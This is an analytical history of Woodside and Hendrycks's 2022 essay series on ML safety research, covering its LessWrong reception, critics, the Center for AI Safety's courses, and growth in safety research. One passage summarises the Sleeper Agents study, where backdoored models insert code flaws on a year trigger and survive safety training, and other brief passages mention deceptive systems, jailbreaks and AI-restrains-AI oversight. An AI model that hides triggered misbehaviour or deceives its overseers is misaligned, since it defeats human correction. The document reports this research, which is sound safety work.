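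Cyberdefence deserved its high rating for tractability. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. But the essay had recommended only clearly defensive work, such as malware detectors, and attackers can also use a program that finds flaws.

A sceptic could object that much of the list consists of existing machine learning topics with a new justification. Adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, calibration, trojans and transparency all had their own literatures before 2022. Woodside and Hendrycks would not have minded, since they wanted problems that ordinary researchers could take up and argued that the neglected parts of familiar fields could still matter. They also wrote that their motivations for each area made a good case together, even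 if no single one was decisive. That reasoning is weaker when the motivations share an assumption. Most of the reasons for anomaly detection, for example, depend on detecting a system that is trying to avoid detection.

Success with present models also may not carry over to dangerous ones. The essay raised this concern about trojans, models with a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. In 2022 the trigger usually just changed a label, which is a poor imitation of an AI that waits for a chance to betray its makers. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, built a closer imitation. Their models wrote sound code when told that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A follow-up by Anthropic, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), found that a probe on the model's internal activity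 could predict the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. It cautioned that the probe might work so well because of how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

Woodside and Hendrycks accepted that some of their areas might prove intractable or produce too many externalities, and that researchers might then have to cut them back. They did not specify what evidence would justify doing so.

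## How alignment researchers responded, and what changed

Woodside and Hendrycks hoped to bring thousands of researchers into safety work, but they first made their case to the much smaller group already worried about AI risk. That group gave the essays respectable scores but wrote very few replies.

### Scores and comments

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and the votes of established users count for more. By 2025 the five essays had these totals there:

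| Essay | Posted in 2022 | Points | Comments | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introduction* | 9 May | 80 | 3 | 6 minutes |
| *A Bird's Eye View* | 9 May | 163 | 8 | 35 minutes |
| *Complex Systems* | 24 May | 58 | 3 | 21 minutes |
| *Perform Tractable Research* | 30 May | 51 | 3 | 25 minutes |
| *Open Problems* | 10 June | 61 | 6 | 36 minutes |

According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, LessWrong users published 5,330 posts that year, or about 440 a month. The third and fourth essays ranked roughly 60th and 70th by score among May's posts, and the fifth ranked roughly 80th in June. All five were in about the top fifth for their month.

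The essays drew far less attention than the posts that dominated the debate. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* appeared five days before the fifth essay and got 921 points and 704 comments, about thirty times as many comments as the whole series. Christiano's reply to it, posted nine days after the fifth essay, got 897 points and 223 comments. Competition from these posts may explain why few people discussed the fifth essay's list of open problems, but it can't explain why the third and fourth essays, which came out before *AGI Ruin*, also got little attention.

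The second essay was the most popular, though hardly anyone argued with it. On the same day, Vael Gates posted transcripts of interviews with AI researchers, which were almost as popular, with 170 points and nine comments. Readers seem to have treated both as reference material. They argued about some of the same subjects elsewhere. The day after the fifth essay, John Wentworth posted *Godzilla Strategies*, which argues against using one powerful AI to restrain another. His post drew 71 comments, compared with three for the much longer fourth essay, which had recommended something close to this.

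Such counts show what LessWrong's voters liked, but not how many people finished the two-hour series or whether any of them changed their research. LessWrong was also only part of the intended audience. Woodside later wrote that he did not expect highly reliable AI to come purely from people who post there, because the community was small and had little money compared with the AI companies. The other two forums provide little further evidence of the essays' reception. The Alignment Forum carries a selection of LessWrong's posts, so its readers overlap heavily. On the EA Forum, the introduction got no comments, while the third essay got several, including the defence of reductionism.

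LessWrong also holds an annual review in which users look back at posts at least a year old. According to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, a post needed two preliminary votes to enter the discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Users gave preliminary votes to 579 posts, and 168 reached the final vote. LessWrong's archive, which records reviews, shows none for the five essays, so none of them can have reached the final vote, although some may have received preliminary votes.

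About 97% of posts missed the final vote, so missing it is normal. It is a little more surprising for the second essay, which had 163 points. Of the 24 posts from June 2022 with more than 150 points, 16 received at least one review, so the essay had a fair chance of getting one. Apparently, by the winter of 2023–24, nobody thought it had mattered enough to review.

### Readers, supporters and silence

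Woodside and Hendrycks thanked eleven people for comments on the drafts. Some were close colleagues, such as Mantas Mazeika and Hendrycks's adviser Jacob Steinhardt. Others included Jacob Hilton, who soon co-wrote the study of reward models and over-optimisation, and Neel Nanda, who later led DeepMind's interpretability team. People who knew the field had therefore read the essays before publication, but they may not have agreed with them, since people often comment on drafts because they disagree.

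The clearest case of agreement is Steinhardt, who later developed the complex systems argument himself and credited Hendrycks. Less prominent readers also picked up the vocabulary. In October 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res, posted *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022). A commenter on the post rejected the plan of building one AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that would prevent anyone from ever building a misaligned AI. The commenter preferred several layers of safety, including monitoring, robustness and alignment, described safety as an ongoing process, and cited Hendrycks.

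Most objections addressed one argument each. Rogers defended theory, an interpretability researcher disputed the comparison with investing, and Christiano defended RLHF. Christiano's defence came about eight months after the essay that set out the rule on externalities.

The theorists' silence is the most striking. Woodside and Hendrycks had written in the introduction that the theorists' field had made little progress and could not absorb many new people. The post drew three comments, none of them a detailed reply from the people it most directly criticised. The theorists may have thought the charge familiar or too brief to answer, or they may have been busy arguing about *AGI Ruin*.

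### Objections to the project as a whole

The first commenter on the introduction agreed with much of it and was glad that someone was writing these ideas down, but questioned two habits that Woodside and Hendrycks wanted to copy from machine learning, one of which was competition. The commenter thought competition was healthy when colleagues on a shared project tried to contribute the most, but harmful when researchers hid their work until they had something impressive, then published only enough data to prove they had done it and left out the dead ends. Safety researchers would lose a lot this way, because a failed safeguard is often worth knowing about.

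The essay's EA Forum copy lists a "highly competitive, pragmatic, no-nonsense culture" among the precedents to follow. The LessWrong copy doesn't, so Woodside and Hendrycks may have removed the line after this comment.

The other habit was judging people by long track records. The commenter thought the field needed many newcomers and didn't have decades to wait for them to build reputations. In academia, established professors can also keep an outdated approach alive until they retire by rejecting rival approaches in reviews and grant decisions. The commenter had moved from academia to industry and was relieved to work with people who wanted the project to succeed, rather than professors who wanted their names in prestigious journals. The commenter's ideal was for everyone to learn as much as possible as soon as possible, whoever got the credit, and even companies only came close to it.

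This is a good objection to academia in general, but it applies less well to machine learning. The second essay had described how deep learning ruined the standing of experts in older methods within a few years, and those experts would presumably have prevented this if they could. The series also did not reserve research for people with long records, since one of its two authors was an undergraduate. The point about hidden failures is harder to answer. Conferences reward new methods that work, and Woodside and Hendrycks did not propose a way to reward researchers for reporting methods that don't.

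Rogers made two complaints that went beyond the dispute over theory. The second essay urged safety researchers to understand the machine learning community so that they could influence it, but gave few instructions for doing so. Rogers asked how knowing the turnover of doctoral students would help convince anybody, and pointed out that attention does not automatically turn into progress, or even into hours of work. Rogers was also disappointed that the series seemed to tell machine learning researchers they could make significant progress on safety without really changing what they were doing.

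Woodside and Hendrycks did ask those researchers to change something, because the rule on capabilities externalities excludes much ordinary work. But Rogers's description was accurate for people who already studied adversarial examples or anomaly detection. The essays mostly gave them a new reason to continue and suggestions for harder versions of their problems.

Someone raised a related worry in the discussion of an overview of technical alignment research that Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published in August 2022: that academics would choose strategies that work on present systems but fail on AGI, because they would be trying to win a competition rather than align an AGI. The overview described the Center for AI Safety from the outside. Woodside, who had worked there full-time until a few weeks earlier, thought the description was fairly good but objected that it gave too much weight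 to robustness and academia. The center also worked on subjects such as machine ethics and hidden triggers in models, and wanted to reach people in industry.

Woodside largely agreed. He replied that the people who define the problems, and to some extent the people who fund them, have to steer everyone else. If they set the incentives well and reward only relevant work, he argued, most researchers don't need to care about existential risk. He said machine learning researchers had already produced some relevant work, mostly by accident. He also accepted that some progress would not carry over to later systems, as long as some did.

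This account explains the division of labour more clearly than the essays do, and it shows how much depends on the few people who define the problems. If they choose a poor benchmark, a thousand competitive researchers will work efficiently to improve their scores on the wrong measure.

Another critic, in a LessWrong thread about how to gain more time before dangerous AI arrives, doubted that persuading the wider community did much good. People who call themselves "concerned" might do nothing further, or might come away with the wrong idea, such as that alignment means teaching moral philosophy to machines or that a little RLHF will solve it. Woodside conceded that vague concern was not very useful, but thought it strange to discount the money and effort that outreach had brought in. He considered moral philosophy and RLHF relevant parts of the subject, though not the whole of it. He also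 argued that spreading a safety culture would help whether or not anyone slowed down, whereas asking only the most careful developers to slow down would leave the less careful ones ahead.

He was much less sure about other attempts to influence organisations and governments. He wrote that such systems are easy to push in the wrong direction, and that he couldn't tell whether some efforts by people he trusted were helping or doing harm, but he still thought people had to try. His position is more cautious than that of the third essay, which encourages readers to improve many diffuse factors and says less about how they might make those factors worse.

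### The center, its course and its applicants

The ideas spread mainly through the Center for AI Safety. In his reply to Larsen and Lifland, Woodside divided the center's work into three kinds:

- Philosophising: working out what dangerous systems might be like and which considerations matter. The center had just announced a fellowship for philosophers.
- Concretisation: turning a vague idea into something researchers can test, such as a benchmark.
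- Iterative improvement: making existing methods gradually better at the test, which the center hoped the machine learning community would do.

He referred readers to the series for a fuller account of how this was supposed to reduce risk. Thus, one of the center's first employees explicitly linked it to the essays. The scheme also partly answers Rogers's question about what influence over the community was for. The center would supply problems, and the community would compete to solve them.

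Plans to train newcomers came before the essays. In early May 2022 Hendrycks, Woodside and several colleagues announced ML Safety Scholars, a paid summer programme that taught students machine learning and then safety. A later programme covered only the safety part. It was much shorter and paid much less, but required participants to know machine learning already. Because the same people had planned both the essays and the first programme, the essays are better understood as the public argument for that plan than as its cause.

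The center also put its ML Safety course online. An oil and gas engineer watched the videos while taking part in Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers, and reviewed them in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer had thought of AI safety as being about sudden leaps in intelligence and abstract ideas such as agency, and was pleased to find a practical approach built on methods that engineers already use. The reviewer counted the lessons on accident models and on combining several imperfect barriers among the best parts.

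But the reviewer often couldn't see how the lessons would prevent a catastrophe. Many of the robustness exercises were about image classifiers, and the reviewer didn't see how rotating pictures would help align an AGI. Woodside agreed, though he thought such exercises could show what robustness requires in general. The course introduced STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents, but never applied it. Its ethics tests looked to the reviewer like pattern recognition on labelled data. Better calibration seemed to make models more powerful, although the course told students to avoid advancing capabilities.

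The reviewer admitted having no experience in machine learning, and some of the criticisms are mistaken. For instance, the essays do explain how calibration differs from accuracy. But the course was for newcomers, so it matters if an attentive newcomer finished it without understanding how its methods were supposed to reduce the risk. Rogers had reached a similar conclusion from the essays.

Some of the confusion was probably deliberate. The reviewer wished the course had included more from the series. A commenter suggested that it might not have because, while some students already worried about extinction, others only wanted the technical material, and a heavy emphasis on existential risk could drive the second group away or stop them from recommending the course. The reviewer replied that it would then be better to drop the chapter on existential risk than to fill it with quotations from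 famous people and never properly examine the arguments. Woodside said the chapter was still unfinished. The exchange shows the practical drawback of the recruiting strategy that Hendrycks had described in 2021. A course that says little about catastrophe attracts more people but gives them less help in choosing which problems matter for preventing one.

Hendrycks offered a stream called Interdisciplinary AI Safety at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Applicants had to summarise the third and fourth essays, with extra credit for substantive disagreement, and write a critique of some prominent alignment work.

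In an application titled *SERI MATS*, a candidate named Kay complained that the argument for safety culture amounted to "Leveson said so" and asked for something like a survey of experts. Kay also thought safety culture overlapped too much with other factors on the list, such as the safety team's budget and size. Both complaints are fair. A good culture may lead a company to fund its safety team, and a well-funded team may improve the culture, so listing them separately gives little guidance on which to change first.

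Kay accepted the case for learning about systems by experimenting on them, but asked how it would work on a system that was deliberately deceiving the experimenters. For the second task, Kay chose the paper that had introduced mesa-optimisation and repeated the third essay's argument that complex systems theory could also have led researchers to the problem. Applicants have a reason to flatter a mentor's ideas, so this is weak evidence that the essays persuaded Kay. It does show that the stream got newcomers to read the essays critically and apply them to other people's work, which most people who voted for the essays probably didn't do.

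Hendrycks's 2024 textbook includes part of the argument, so students can now learn it without reading the 2022 posts. The chapter on *Complex Systems* begins by classifying both AI systems and the societies around them as complex, and warns that interventions in such systems often have unintended side effects.

The center's most visible success was a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was a large step towards winning over leading researchers, a goal of the third essay, but it did not commit them to a particular kind of research.

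### Whether the share of safety research grew

Woodside and Hendrycks estimated that about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021 dealt with safety, whereas Hendrycks wanted more than a third of the research community to work on it. A conference with 3,000 papers would have 60 safety papers at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. If the conference doubled in size in the meantime, it would need 2,000. To go from 2% to a third in ten years, the number of safety papers would have to grow faster than the total by a yearly factor of

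(33.3 / 2)^(1/10) ≈ 1.32

or about 32% a year on top of the growth of the field.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory later studied a much larger collection of papers and also estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. It found that the annual number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled over that time. So safety research was growing quickly before the series could have had any effect, but its share was still far below a third. The count ends in the year the essays appeared, so it can't show whether they changed anything.

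Counting people gives a smaller share, 0.3%. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities, 30,000 of whom had attended the ICML conference. A 2% share of those 100,000 would be 2,000 safety researchers. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. Woodside and Hendrycks counted robustness and monitoring as safety, while the post expressed doubts about much of the work that even alignment researchers were doing.

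The definition also affects what a rising share would mean. An author who studies adversarial examples can add the word "safety" to an abstract without changing the experiment. Hendrycks wanted to make safety respectable, so some relabelling would be a natural result of his success, and it would look like growth in a simple count of papers. A better measure would be the number of researchers who chose a different problem because of its bearing on catastrophe, but nobody has counted them.

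### Other causes of the turn to experiments

Alignment research became more empirical after 2022, and much of it now resembles what the series recommended, with shared tests, language models and published scores. But the change had begun before the essays appeared. In the four days before the first one, Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, published the results of training a model against an adversary for high-stakes use, and opened applications for its second machine learning course for alignment researchers. One of its leaders, Buck Shlegeris, also urged people to study language models from the outside, as black boxes. About three hours before Woodside and Hendrycks posted their introduction, Sam Bowman advertised jobs in language model alignment at New York University.

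Companies were also hiring. On 13 May, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving announced in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* that they wanted research scientists and engineers. One team studied how to avoid an AI that knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. The other worked on getting very capable agents to do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what that is. DeepMind could not have planned two teams in four days, so the essays can't have been the reason. The announcement drew 34 comments on LessWrong, more than all five essays together. A salary and access to DeepMind's models may well have mattered more than an argument about research paradigms to a young researcher deciding between theory and experiments in 2022.

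Woodside and Hendrycks had wanted machine learning researchers to take safety seriously. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November, anybody could watch a language model confidently state falsehoods or comply with cleverly worded requests it was meant to refuse. Hendrycks's ideas and ChatGPT both drew attention to safety, as Steinhardt's post *Complex systems are hard to control* shows. He credited Hendrycks with the underlying idea but opened with ChatGPT, whose release had made control a more pressing question.

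People outside the companies could do more once developers released capable open models. The attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023 depended on such releases because it used a language model's gradients, which are available only to someone who has the model's weights. The essays could not have provided that access, but the center may have helped in another way, since it was already planning in 2022 to give academics shared computing power and engineering support. Woodside explained that many academics had no money for computing, and that those who did often lacked the staff to use it.

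One way to separate the series' influence from these other causes is to look at advice that few others were giving. By that test, the advice that spread widely was advice that companies and other researchers already had reasons to follow. Many people recommended experiments on language models in 2022, so the spread of such experiments is weak evidence of any one person's influence. The rule against capabilities externalities was much more distinctive. Hendrycks and his colleagues followed it in their own papers and built measurements around it, but companies kept using RLHF, the major conferences did not adopt the x-risk sheets, and penalties on a model's power remained rare.

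The complex systems approach had other supporters. Jan Kulveit and a colleague announced a research group on the alignment of complex systems only eleven days after the third essay, so they must have been planning it for some time. Their announcement got 91 points and 20 comments, compared with 58 points and 3 comments for the essay.

In 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind adopted an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda had commented on drafts of the 2022 series, but he attributed the change to his team's own experiments and did not trace it to the essays.
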